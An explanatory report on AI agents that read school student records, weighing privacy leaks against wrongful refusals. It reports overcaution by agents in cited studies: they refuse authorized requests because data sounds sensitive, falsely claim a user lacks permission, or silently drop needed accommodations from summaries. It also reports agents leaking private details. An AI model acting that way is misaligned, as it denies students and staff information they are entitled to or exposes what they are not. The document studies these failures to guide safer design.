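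*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of which kinds of outside use are riskiest. The study tested agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a platform for software developers. In 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, at least one model leaked private details. The same happened in 22 of the 42 tasks that involved a contact form, but in only one of the 26 that involved finding a product and adding it to a wish list.

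Short searches seem safer than tools that take free text, but a translation service needs the full text to work. The study checked what the agents typed into websites but did not check what reached the company running the model.

### Do privacy instructions help?

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to protect privacy. In five of the six main studies, researchers tried this on at least one model, and leaks fell each time. The effect on the agent's usefulness varied.

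| Study | Newest models tested | Leak rate without added instructions | Task success | Effect of privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.5–94.4% of tasks | 94–99% | Not tested |
| Goel and Gurevych | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7–98.3% of tasks | 44–97% | On three models, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks; success rose from 63% to 86% |
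| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8–52.0% of cases (fetching too much) | 54–86% | On five models, the rate fell by 4 to 13 points, but more than half of it remained |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5, Kimi K2 | 15.8–50.9% of scenarios | 53–96% of needed information | On GPT-5, leaks fell from 28% to 21–22%; needed information fell from 93% to 81–85% |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | 15–69% of facts over five runs | 44–59% of needed facts | On GPT-5, stricter wording cut both leaks and needed facts |
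| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10–46% of tasks | 33–48% | On GPT-4o, leaks fell from 36% to 8.5%; success fell from 46% to 42% |

The leak rates measure different things, so a lower rate in one row doesn't mean the models in that row are safer than those in another.

Goel and Gurevych got the best result by having the agent name the recipient and the norms that apply to that person before writing the message. This may work because it makes the agent choose what to include instead of just saying less. Some of the gain could come from fewer refusals, since GPT-5.4, one of the three models they used, had refused so many requests before. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar instruction, it left out more of the needed information than it did without the instruction, but less than when it was told to withhold anything sensitive. Naming the recipient looks promising,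 but it's too early to say that it has no drawbacks.

Filtering the finished message worked badly. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model, which didn't know the task, remove sensitive material from each draft. Leaks fell from 38% to 10%, but success fell from 63% to 23% because the filter also removed information the recipient needed. A school filter that deletes health information from every email would also delete it from a message telling Luis's chemistry teacher that Luis has seizures.

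An agent that can explain privacy rules doesn't necessarily follow them. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it should share particular private details, it gave the privacy-protecting answer 92% of the time. When it carried out the same tasks, it protected those details only 64% of the time. They present this as a general pattern, but their main results show the opposite for both Llama models, which protected privacy more often when doing the tasks than when answering questions about them. A sales demonstration in which an agent correctly explains FERPA is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a gradebook.

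### How far do these results apply to schools?

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing agents on FERPA, using tasks based on seven privacy laws. Agents violated FERPA at a higher rate than any provision of the other six, often by revealing records such as a person's performance history. They did better with the health-privacy law HIPAA and with the Americans with Disabilities Act's rules on medical information. They also protected some types of information better than others, leaking on average 17% of credit-card details and 29% of Social Security numbers, but 85% of personal preferences.

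AI agents seem to protect information that looks sensitive but disclose information that looks ordinary too readily. Much of a school's data, such as quiz scores, lateness records and reading groups, looks ordinary. An agent might therefore withhold a diagnosis from a teacher who needs it, yet tell a volunteer which children are in the lowest reading group.

The FERPA result calls for some caution. The tasks used general office software, not a student information system. The agents didn't receive the text of the law or the rules for each task, though a district could give its agent such rules. Language models wrote the tasks and decided which information flows the laws forbid. A human reviewer agreed with 94% of the "protected" labels in a sample, but thought a scholarship committee might properly see a student's detailed academic record, which the label forbade.

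No published test seems to have measured leaks from an agent that is connected to a student information system and works under real staff roles and FERPA's exceptions. *ITAS* (2026) describes a university tutoring system designed with FERPA in mind, in which the agent that analyzes student activity receives pseudonyms instead of names and email addresses. The paper does not measure how often agents leak.

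The general results apply best to assistants that search staff email and shared files, because the tests used the same kinds of software and requests. They apply less well to an agent that uses each teacher's own login, because the database then limits which students' records it can reach. But the agent could still pass information the teacher is allowed to see to a volunteer who isn't.

The tests leave out several features of schools. Many people who ask a school for information have a legal right to it, such as a father requesting his daughter's file or a teacher who must follow an IEP. An agent that withholds information could score well on a privacy test and still break the law by refusing one of these requests. Many people at a school also use the same system over many months, while *PrivacyFlow* points out that recent benchmarks mostly test an agent with one user and one task at a time.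 The memory tests run longer, but they don't cover situations such as a coach asking about something a counselor said.

Developers have released newer models since Guo and colleagues ran their tests, and none of the six studies covers them. Upgrading to a newer model won't necessarily fix the problem for a district. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash leaked personal information in 93.7% of tasks, and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 94.4%.

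## When does hiding information harm a student, and where should the line be drawn?

A district worried about leaks might set its agent to refuse every question about disability. Luis, the tenth-grader with epilepsy and a reading disability, might then take a chemistry test without the extra time in his IEP because the agent wouldn't tell his new teacher about it. IDEA requires the district to inform that teacher, so this refusal can break the law.

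Withholding information does the most damage when the person asking can't get it elsewhere in time. If the agent refuses on Friday and the test is on Monday, the teacher can ask the special-education office, but she probably can't if it refuses five minutes before the test. The school could let Luis retake the test, but he has already seen the questions. Colleges are often stricter. *Accessibility, Safety, and Accommodation Burden in U.S. Higher Education Syllabi* (2025) notes that many state that accommodations are "not retroactive", so a student whose instructor learns of them late may have no remedy.

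### How an agent comes to withhold too much

The bluntest cause of harm is a filter that removes every disability field before the data reaches the model. In the student information system, "extended time: 1.5" may sit next to a diagnosis code, and the filter drops both. If a substitute then asks who in third period gets extra time, the model has no record of those students and may answer "nobody." Filters that cover a whole topic can block a great deal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

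A model can also refuse because a request sounds sensitive, even if the user has permission. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi, et al., 2026) examined 500 cases in which agents failed to carry out an authorized request. In 22% of them, the agent refused because of the type of information, giving reasons such as "this is HR data" and citing nothing about the user's authority. In another 12%, it claimed that the user lacked a permission, although it had received no information showing this. A model could easily refuse an authorized request for a student's IEP in the same way.

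Removing names can make correct information useless. If a teacher turns on the name filter in Canvas MCP, the volunteer-built connector, and asks who hasn't submitted an assignment, she gets a list of codes such as "Student_abc123". She can match the codes to names with a file on her computer, but a substitute using another computer can't. If an agent handled accommodations this way, the substitute would learn that Student_abc123 gets extra time but not which student that is.

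Finally, an agent can leave something out of a summary. Suppose a counselor asks for a one-page handover on Luis for his new teachers, and the agent has instructions to protect health information. It writes about his interests and grades but leaves out the rest period he needs after a seizure.

Agents that try to protect privacy may leave a job incomplete more often than they refuse it. *PrivacyFlow* tested a method that makes an agent plan its disclosures before acting. With one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the method introduced 201 new task failures in cases where the agent leaked nothing either way. In 178 of these, the agent acted but did the job incompletely, most often by leaving out essential details or entering something wrong. In the other 23, it took no action, usually because it openly refused. The tasks were simulated errands involving email, calendars and notes, so the proportions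 could differ in a school.

### Why silent omission is worse

If an agent openly refuses, the teacher knows she is missing something. She can ask a colleague, open the case system or complain to the technology office. If the agent silently leaves out an accommodation, she has no reason to do any of this. She may be more confident than before she asked, since the handover page looks complete.

Silent omissions are also harder for the district to find than refusals. Software can count refusals in the agent's logs, and a sudden rise in September would suggest a wrong permission setting. To find an omission, someone has to compare the agent's answer with the student's plan. Luis might notice, but a younger child may not know what the plan says, and a teenager may not want to mention the omission in front of the class.

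Anthropic faced a similar complaint from researchers after it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that silently switched some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company kept the restriction but made the switch visible, and promised that software using the model would receive a reason when a request is refused. A district could likewise keep a restriction on diagnoses and still tell teachers that it exists.

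### What the measurements show

Researchers usually measure over-refusal in language models with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) found that six models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts in the older XSTest collection, but 15.2% to 45.2% in the harder FalseReject collection. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

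*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied refusals to prompts that describe a person's social or demographic background. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less often than older ones, but the newest Gemma models tested refused far more often than the earliest.

We can learn little from these tests about how an agent handles a teacher's question, which is proper or improper depending on who is asking. Siu and colleagues came closer to this problem with 135 pairs of requests set in a fictional consulting firm. The two requests in a pair are identical except for one fact, such as whether the user has permission to see the file, so the agent should carry out one and refuse the other. An agent that always refuses or always complies scores zero.

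The ten models often failed to refuse unauthorized requests and often failed to complete authorized ones. They refused 40% of unauthorized requests when they had no information about permissions or who had written a document, and 86% when they had it. They completed about the same share of authorized requests either way, 61% without this information and 63% with it.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. With full information, GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused 32% of unauthorized ones. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more than 90% of unauthorized requests and completed more than 70% of authorized ones.

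A school shouldn't expect exactly these rates. In two-thirds of the pairs, the instruction came from a document the agent was reading, and caution is easier to defend in that case. Some failures happened because the test stopped agents after five turns. Without those failures, the completion rate with full information would have been about 67%. The researchers ran the main tests in April and May 2026, and developers have released newer models since. But a smaller group of pairs set in a hospital gave similar results, so the problem isn't limited to consulting.

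An agent can leak less without refusing more often. In tests by Goel and Gurevych, GPT-5.4's overall leak rate was low partly because it refused some scenarios, and it leaked in 32% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7% of scenarios and still leaked less than GPT-5.4, both overall and in the scenarios it attempted. A district that looks only at the overall leak rate can therefore mistake an agent that often refuses to help for one that protects information while helping.

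Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports wrongly granted and wrongly denied access separately. One small model decided correctly about 81% of the time. It denied only 5.5% of valid requests but granted 43% of invalid ones.

There seems to be no published test of how often an agent, given realistic staff roles, class lists, IEPs and 504 plans, withholds details of an accommodation from someone who needs them. No study appears to have checked whether students still received their accommodations in class after an agent refused to share those details.

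One task sequence in PrivacyFlow could serve as a model for such a test. A mother's agent has to send her son's three main accommodations to the IEP coordinator at his new school without revealing an undisclosed second diagnosis, an earlier suspension or her divorce. The test therefore checks both whether the agent leaves out needed information and whether it leaks private information. But this agent works for a parent, who can choose what to tell the school, whereas a district has to tell teachers about accommodations.

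### An invented example

The following invented numbers show how a district might compare two filters if it could measure both kinds of error. In one month, staff make 500 requests that involve accommodation data. The agent should answer 400 of them and refuse 100.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Proper requests wrongly blocked | 15% of 400 = 60 | 30% of 400 = 120 |
| Improper requests wrongly answered | 2% of 100 = 2 | 1% of 100 = 1 |

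Filter A causes 60 wrongful blocks and two leaks, while filter B causes 120 wrongful blocks and one leak. Filter B is better only if an average leak does more harm than 60 average wrongful blocks.

This threshold depends on who is asking as well as on the filters. If most users are teachers asking about their own students, 490 of the 500 requests might be proper. Filter B would then block about 74 more proper requests than filter A each month but prevent only one more leak every ten months. It would be better only if one leak were worse than 735 blocked proper requests.

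The district also can't learn the error rates by watching the agent for a month, because the difference between two leaks and one could easily be due to chance. It would need to test each filter on about 2,300 improper requests to distinguish a 2% leak rate from a 1% rate with reasonable confidence.

A more basic problem is that the sum counts all leaks as equal and all blocks as equal. Luis may be embarrassed if the agent tells a coach that he gets extra time, but a boy could be in danger if it tells his violent father where he now lives. Similarly, a teacher who can't see that a student prefers the front row has lost little compared with one who can't see what to do after a student's seizure. A district would do better to calculate separately for each type of information, which would probably favor a permissive rule for extra time and a strict one for a protected address.

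A single leak can also expose thousands of students, and the Illuminate breach exposed far more. The intruder in that case copied whole databases with a stolen key. A filter that checks one answer at a time would not have stopped this, so the breach doesn't justify accepting any number of blocked answers to prevent a leak. A limit on how many records the agent can retrieve would address mass exposure more directly, and it needn't prevent a substitute teacher from learning about one student's extra time.

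Some blocks are easy to resolve, which favors the stricter filter, B. If teachers can resolve 50 of every 60 extra blocks by asking a colleague, with almost no effort, only ten remain. Filter B is then the better choice if one leak is worse than ten blocks, rather than 60. But this works only if the agent says that it is withholding something, because otherwise teachers won't know to ask. Asking a colleague can also cause a leak, for example if the colleague is in a hurry and forwards the whole IEP to the wrong substitute.

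The sum doesn't show who is harmed, either. Sixty blocks could affect 60 students once each, or Luis in every class for weeks. The second pattern is also more serious legally, and a district couldn't defend it by pointing to a leak the filter prevented for someone else.

### Separating the accommodation from the diagnosis

A district can control more than how readily the agent refuses, so it isn't limited to choosing between the two filters. It can often reduce both errors by changing which data the agent receives and what happens to its answers.

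A school could store an accommodation, such as "extra time, quiet room", separately from the reason for it, so that a teacher's agent can read the accommodation without retrieving the diagnosis. Colleges already work roughly like this. A student gives medical documents to an accessibility office, and instructors see only a letter listing the accommodations.

*Say Something Else* (2026) supports this approach more generally, arguing that fixed filtering rules are not enough for an agent, which has to judge how much information is sufficient for the purpose. An agent can replace a detail with a more general one instead of suppressing it. A volunteer on a museum trip might need to know that a child must sit down every half hour, but not which condition makes this necessary.

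Accommodations can never be completely separated from diagnoses, because some accommodations reveal the diagnosis. For example, "May check her blood sugar during exams" suggests diabetes. Some teachers also need to know about the condition, such as a swimming coach who has to recognize a seizure. Teachers who carry out an IEP still need access to the full document.

Someone also has to keep the list accurate. If the IEP team changes "time and a half" to "double time" and nobody updates the separate field, the agent will give every teacher the old accommodation. Having the case system fill in the field automatically prevents some of these errors, but many 504 plans exist only as documents, which staff would have to convert.

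### Limiting access by class roster

Scoping by roster means the software looks up a teacher's current students and gives the agent access only to those students' accommodations. A chemistry teacher can ask about Luis but not about a student at another school. Ordinary code enforces this limit, so access doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on how persuasively someone words a request.

Some evidence supports keeping such decisions out of the model. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) tested whether models given a user's database permissions would answer only permitted questions. On the harder of the two sets of databases, GPT-4o-mini answered 24% of the questions it should have refused, and 35% of its refusals were wrong. Adding a separate step to check each database query against the permissions cut these figures to 5% and about 22%. Longer and more complex policies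 made every system less reliable. The models are old and fairly small, but a district still shouldn't rely on pasting a long set of access rules into an agent's instructions.

Class rosters are least reliable when teachers most need them, such as in the first week of school, when students change classes daily. A one-day substitute may not appear in the system, and counselors, nurses and bus drivers have responsibilities that don't match a class list. A roster also can't show whether a teacher has a good reason to look at a particular record, so the information available about each student still needs limits.

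Even a perfect access check doesn't ensure that an agent will answer authorized requests. Siu and colleagues calculated that if software blocked every unauthorized action, agents would still have handled both requests correctly in only 63% of pairs, because they failed to carry out so many authorized actions. For a routine question, a district could avoid this failure by having ordinary software display the accommodations for a teacher's class. The model would be useful for drafting and explaining, but it wouldn't control whether the teacher sees the list.

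### Pseudonyms that the school can reverse

With pseudonyms, the model receives codes in place of students' names, and software inside the school restores the names before the teacher reads the answer. The outside company receives less identifying information, and the teacher still learns which student needs extra time.

Canvas MCP implements part of this design. It always gives the same student the same code, so the model can detect that Student_abc123 has missed three assignments. It also creates a file on the teacher's computer that links codes to names. This prevents unmatchable records only if everyone who needs the names can get them restored, but Canvas MCP's guide for educators describes the file as one the teacher consults herself.

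The protection also works only if the teacher turns the setting on, and anyone who gets the linking file can identify the students. The guide calls the feature "FERPA-compliant", but codes alone can't guarantee compliance. The guide also requires Claude Desktop, which uses a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, so its promise that all data stays on the user's machine can't be literally true of text the connector passes to Claude Desktop.

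*ITAS*, the university tutoring system, goes further by applying its pseudonyms when it stores each event and keeping the key to real identities in a separate system. The instructor's agent receives the results of a fixed set of database queries and has no tool for running others. So even if someone tricks the agent, it can't look up a student's name.

This protects names well, but it wouldn't work for accommodations without a way to restore the names, because a teacher giving a test has to know which student gets extra time. ITAS helps an instructor with questions that can be answered without names, such as where in a lecture students stopped watching. In one case, students had stopped before a topic that none of the exercises covered, and the instructor added exercises on it.

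Students' own words can also reveal who they are, despite the pseudonyms. The paper states that the agent's data never contained personally identifiable information, but the agent reads students' chat messages, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that such text can identify its author. Only five students used the system in the one-semester pilot, so the instructor might have recognized some of them from their questions. Nobody tested the system against deliberate attacks.

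A district could instead run the model inside its own network and keep the names. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a small model that drafts plans on one workstation with a consumer graphics card. The model took about four minutes per interview, and the raw interviews never had to leave the school's network. But it handles one narrow task, and the district would still need to limit staff access.

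### Telling the user what is missing

An agent can also give a partial answer and explain what it has left out. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5 in 2025, when it moved away from training models to either comply fully or refuse outright, and toward training them to give safe partial answers. A school agent could tell a substitute that Luis gets time and a half, that it has left out medical information, and that the nurse can help in an emergency.

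The notice should name a person or office that can answer the teacher's question. "I can't help with that" gives the teacher no next step, and "contact your administrator" may not help at 7:50 in the morning. If the 504 coordinator is away, the notice needs to name someone else.

A notice can leak information too. If it appears only for students with a 504 plan, anyone who sees it learns that the student has one. The agent can avoid this by attaching the same notice to every student's summary, though teachers may stop reading a sentence they see 30 times a day. For staff entitled to know about the plan, a specific notice is better.

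The software that removes a field from a record should add the notice itself rather than leave it to the model. If the field is removed before the model reads the record, the model may be unable to detect that anything is missing. ITAS instructs its agent to report when the data doesn't contain an answer, which helps with obvious gaps but not with a record that looks complete.

### Asking a person to approve

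A person can review what an agent has prepared before it reaches anyone else. In *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (2026), Concordia University Wisconsin kept student records on a secure server and reviewed the researchers' code and results before releasing anything. Such careful review works for research, where waiting is acceptable, but not for a teacher who needs an answer before class.

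Agents differ in how often they ask for approval. With PrivacyFlow's planning method, GPT-5.4 consulted the user in 89% of steps and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 3%. Counting approved disclosures as acceptable raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 70% to 98% of task sequences. But the "user" was another language model that accepted most proposals, so the improvement doesn't show that real people would make good decisions. A secretary who has to approve nearly every step will probably start clicking "yes" without reading.

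Approval also catches leaks more reliably than it catches omissions. A counselor who previews an email can see that it mentions a diagnosis, but she may not notice that it leaves out the quiet room. She would be more likely to notice if the screen showed the student's accommodations next to the draft. The agent would interrupt her less often if it asked for approval only when a message goes outside the school or contains health information, but it could then misjudge which messages qualify.

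### Strict defaults or access by role?

The main argument for strict defaults is that a district can correct many wrongly refused requests later but can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis. A new agent will also reveal errors in the district's data and permissions, which are safer to find while the agent has little access. The district can then loosen the rules as it learns which refusals were wrong.

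OpenAI makes this case for GPT-5.6, whose cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It admits that the safeguards also hinder harmless users and plans to reduce this problem over time. Until then, those users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Anthropic likewise warned Fable 5 users that they might see more false positives while it refined its safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

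The comparison with schools is weak in one respect. A programmer whose request is blocked knows it and can try another model. If an agent refuses a request from Luis's teacher, Luis is the one harmed, and he may never know about the refusal. Starting with strict rules also helps only if someone reviews the refusals and loosens the rules, which may never happen with a vendor's default settings.

Access by role is based on each person's job. Luis's chemistry teacher must provide his accommodations, so the agent should show them to her without making her justify the request, because the school has already decided that she needs this information. Blocking her as a precaution also harms students with disabilities. If an agent keeps refusing, staff may turn to less secure methods, such as emailing entire plans to each other.

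A role as broad as "teacher" fits hundreds of employees and will give some of them more student information than they need. Roles also don't control where the agent sends information after a person retrieves it.

Access based on both role and class roster is the better default for accommodations, because the need is predictable and the information is usually less sensitive than the diagnosis. Strict defaults make more sense for diagnoses, protected addresses, bulk exports and messages to people outside the school, because fewer people have an urgent need and mistakes are harder to undo.

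The one-day substitute remains difficult under either approach. A strict default would probably refuse her, while a general "substitute" role might show her the plans of every student in the school. The office could instead assign her to the absent teacher's classes when she arrives and end her access when the school day ends. The agent could then show her that Luis gets extra time, but only if the office assigns her before the test begins.

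## What should a district require before it connects an agent?

A district decides much of what an agent can access when it reviews the product, signs the contract and sets up the connector, before any teacher uses the agent. Districts' existing routine for buying software works reasonably well for an online gradebook, but it misses several things that matter when an agent reads student records.

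### How districts buy software

Typically someone reviews the product, and then the district signs a data privacy agreement with the vendor and adds the product to a list of approved tools.

The review often starts with a few questions. MOREnet, which supports technology in Missouri's schools, suggests asking whether an application collects identifiable student data, whether it shares that data with anyone, and whether the data creates an education record. If any answer is yes, MOREnet strongly recommends an agreement. For AI, it also suggests asking whether the system is "open" or "closed", and warns that an open one may require parental consent. "Closed" usually means that the company keeps a customer's data away from other users and doesn't use it to train AI. However, an agent on a closed system can still show a counselor's notes to an attendance clerk.

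An approved list works best for products the district pays for, because a teacher can start using a free tool without telling anyone. According to MeriTalk SLG, Anthropic suggested when it launched Claude for Teachers that teachers could provide attendance records, diagnostic results, rosters and notes. An essay published by the National Education Policy Center called this "playing with fire." TCEA, a Texas association for education technology, warned teachers that having a free account doesn't mean their district has approved the tool. It advised them not to upload names, grades or IEP information unless the district has authorized that specific use.

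Anthropic later replaced those examples, and an individual teacher's account does come with a data processing agreement, but the district has little control over that account. With a district account, administrators can delete any member's data, and Anthropic deletes its own copies within 30 days if the district leaves. Anthropic's domain capture feature moves teachers who had already signed up with a district email address into the managed account. This brings some unapproved use under the district's control, though presumably not use by teachers who signed up with a personal address.

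### The national agreement

Few districts can negotiate a separate privacy contract with every vendor, so many use a shared one. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, part of a nonprofit called Access 4 Learning whose members include schools and districts, released its first national agreement in 2020. Schools and companies had struggled to write contracts that met both sides' needs and contained the clauses that various laws require (Future of Privacy Forum, *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches*). The consortium published the current version, 2.2, in November 2025 (EdLaw, *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*).

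When a district signs the agreement with a vendor, the vendor can also sign a "general offer" that lets any other district accept the same terms without negotiating. A public registry holds the signed copies. Wallis (2026) told Vermont's legislature that more than 275,000 agreements had been signed since 2016. These cover far fewer products, since hundreds of districts can accept one vendor's offer.

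The *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, which the lawyer Mark Williams wrote with members of the consortium, has several terms that suit agents well. It designates the vendor as a school official under the district's direct control and limits the use of student data to the listed services and the district's instructions. "Student data" includes information the vendor creates or infers, so it should cover an agent's summary of a discipline file or a saved note about Maya's treatment. The agreement also treats all student data as education records for its own purposes. That doesn't bind a court, but the vendor must respond within 30 days when the district asks for data it can't retrieve itself, which helps the district meet FERPA's 45-day limit if a parent asks for transcripts.

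The National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA) has a schedule that lists the types of data each product collects, with separate lines for disability information, medical alerts, and IEP or 504 services. Since version 2.1, the vendor has had to mark each type as required or optional for each product (Access 4 Learning, *NDPA v2.1*). If an agent's vendor marks all three as required, the district should ask why the agent needs them.

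However, the agreement has no AI terms. According to EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard*, the words "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" don't appear in it. Some clauses that are harmless for a gradebook cause trouble with an agent:

- The vendor may use de-identified data to develop and improve its own products, even after the contract ends. It could read this as permission to train a model on de-identified transcripts.
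- The ban on disclosing student data doesn't apply to disclosures to people the district has authorized to use the service. If an agent tells a football coach about a student's 504 plan, the vendor can argue that the coach was an authorized user.
- The vendor's subprocessors, meaning the outside companies that handle data for it, must protect student data as strictly as the vendor does. But the clause doesn't require the vendor to name them, so the district may not know whose language model receives its records.
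- The vendor can add "new or enhanced capabilities" to the agreement by sending the district a notice. If the district doesn't object in writing within 30 days, the addition takes effect.

The last clause could matter most, because a district that bought a student information system three years ago might receive a notice in July that the product now includes an agent. The district doesn't have to buy or use the agent, but if nobody reads the notice, the agreement will cover an agent the district hasn't reviewed.

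According to Access 4 Learning's *NDPA v2*, the consortium's guidance limits the state supplement to terms that specific laws require. A district in a state with no law on AI training therefore can't add terms on it to the standard version. It needs the "District-Modified" or "Vendor-Specific" version, or a clause in its main contract with the vendor. Modifying the privacy agreement is safer, because that agreement overrides the main contract if the two conflict over student data.

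Some agreements already contain such additions. One for Colorado, posted by Wilson Language Training (2026), forbids the company to train AI models on student data and gives it 72 hours to report a subprocessor's misuse of data. Other vendors use their own forms. The student data agreement that OpenAI (2025) signed, which is in the consortium's registry, limits the company's use of student data to providing its services or doing what privacy laws or the agreement permit. It also lets OpenAI use and disclose student data as "permitted under the Services Agreement," so a district has to read that contract too to know what it has allowed.

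### A standard written for AI

In September 2026, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), its New York City affiliate the United Federation of Teachers, and Microsoft announced contract terms written for AI in schools. The terms are set out in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which is formally an agreement between AI companies and the academy, a teacher-training center that the AFT set up with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was still negotiating in September, and Anthropic signed in November.

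The standard forbids companies from using "covered data" to train, fine-tune, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. Covered data includes prompts, outputs, uploaded files and saved memory, and the ban applies even after the company removes identifying details. This closes the gap that the national agreement leaves for de-identified data. The only exception is for safety and security. A company may process the minimum data needed to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming, threats or intrusions, and may use that data to improve the specific tool that detects them. The company has to show that each use qualifies.

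A separate category, "telemetry", covers de-identified technical data about how the product runs. Companies may use it to improve products but not to train generative models. An error count clearly belongs in this category, but it is less clear whether a de-identified record of which tools an agent called does.

The standard gives a company up to 180 days to remove data from its active systems after the district starts deletion, while the national agreement allows 60. Backups also have a limit of 180 days, and if that period starts only when the first one ends, a student's details could remain for almost a year. The standard doesn't reduce any stronger protection in a district's own contract, so a district that has the 60-day term should keep it.

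The standard's breach clause is stronger. A company must notify the district within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach, while the national agreement counts 72 hours from confirmation. The standard also defines a breach to include unauthorized changes to data and its destruction, so the clause might apply if an agent exceeds its permissions and clears a student's 504 flag.

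A district can have the product's memory feature turned off. If it stays on, people must be able to see what the product has saved about them, erase it, and use the product without the memory feature. The definition of memory files, as what the product saves "about a user," seems written for a user whose own details the product remembers. But Maya isn't a user of her counselor's agent. Another sentence gives these rights, "where applicable," to any individual whose student data the product retains, which could include her. The company may use a memory file only to serve that individual user. If the counselor is the user, this should stop the agent from passing the note to Maya's track coach.

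The clause on agents covers any feature that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing settings or accessing another company's systems. Districts must be able to disable these features for students. A feature that takes consequential actions on a student's behalf outside the provider's own systems must stay off until an administrator enables it. More broadly, the clause requires the district's explicit approval, scoped permissions, appropriate human oversight and complete audit logging for "any such capability".

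Those are sensible conditions for a records agent. The standard also requires companies to log all access to covered data in enough detail to reconstruct what happened, but they only have to keep the logs for 180 days. If an agent fails to give a teacher Luis's accommodations in September, the log may be gone by April, well before his mother's deadlines to file a state complaint or request a hearing.

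### How far the standard reaches

The standard covers only products that a company designs and markets primarily for students, educators and administrators. It excludes general-purpose tools for productivity, communication, search and "workplace assistance", even when a school licenses them. A general assistant that searches staff email and shared files therefore looks excluded, even though it can access copies of IEPs. Claude for Teachers appears to be covered because Anthropic designed it for educators. Before relying on the standard, a district should ask the vendor for a written list of the products it covers.

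The default-off rule protects students who use an agent, but most agents that read records work for staff. An agent that emails grades to parents at a teacher's request isn't acting on behalf of a student. The final condition, on approval, permissions and logs, could still apply to that agent, because "any such capability" most naturally refers to every action-taking feature. A vendor could argue that the rest of the clause is about students. The definition of an agentic feature leaves out tools that only produce information, so a vendor might also argue that answering "Which students have a 504 plan?" isn't an action. A district can avoid both arguments by adding a sentence to its own contract that applies the condition to staff agents, including those that only read records.

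It is also unclear which districts have these protections. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said they would take effect for every district on November 1, even if the district did nothing. But the text makes them available on request, and Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, describes terms that districts "can add" to their agreements. By December, about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding them, according to *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (Keierleber).

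Anthropic's signed version of the standard, published by the National Academy for AI Instruction, has the same procedure for requests. But *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that, according to the union, the standard applies automatically to existing district agreements for Claude for Teachers, and AFT (2026) describes it as enforceable in "thousands" of schools. In either case, a district that may have to enforce the terms should get them into its own contract.

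Once the standard's terms are in its contract, the district can end the contract over a serious breach that the company doesn't fix, and can seek damages. Otherwise enforcement depends mainly on the academy, which can expel a company from the standard after giving it time to correct the problem. The academy has some reason to be lenient, since it exists through a $23 million partnership with the companies. A company can also leave the standard on 60 days' notice.

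The standard does little about overblocking. It calls for accessible products and fairness testing, which may help disabled students. But it doesn't require an agent to show a teacher the accommodations she is legally responsible for providing. A checklist attached to Microsoft's version includes an "IDEA Compliance Attestation", where the company cites its accessibility features. Those features could help Luis read a chemistry test, but his teacher wouldn't learn from them that he gets extra time.

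### Critics and replies

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger" because it didn't adequately address AI's effects on learning and well-being. Justin Spelhaug, who leads Microsoft's work with schools, replied that the terms let the company "raise the bar" and respond to some of these concerns, and that companies have a special responsibility until lawmakers act. A privacy contract isn't evidence that a product helps children learn, so better wording wouldn't resolve Clancy's main objection. But that objection isn't a reason for a district that already uses the product to reject the terms.

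Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, questions how well the standard protects de-identified data. In one example, an AI tool connects a teacher's notes on dyslexia, a student's essay about a family fight in Maine, and another teacher's request for help with a letter about a divorce, which together could reveal who the student is. Re-identification is a real risk, though Sparks notes that no study has tested it on student data. The example is a weaker criticism of this standard, because essays and teachers' prompts are covered data, and companies can't train on them even with names removed. The risk is greater if a company classifies too much data as telemetry.

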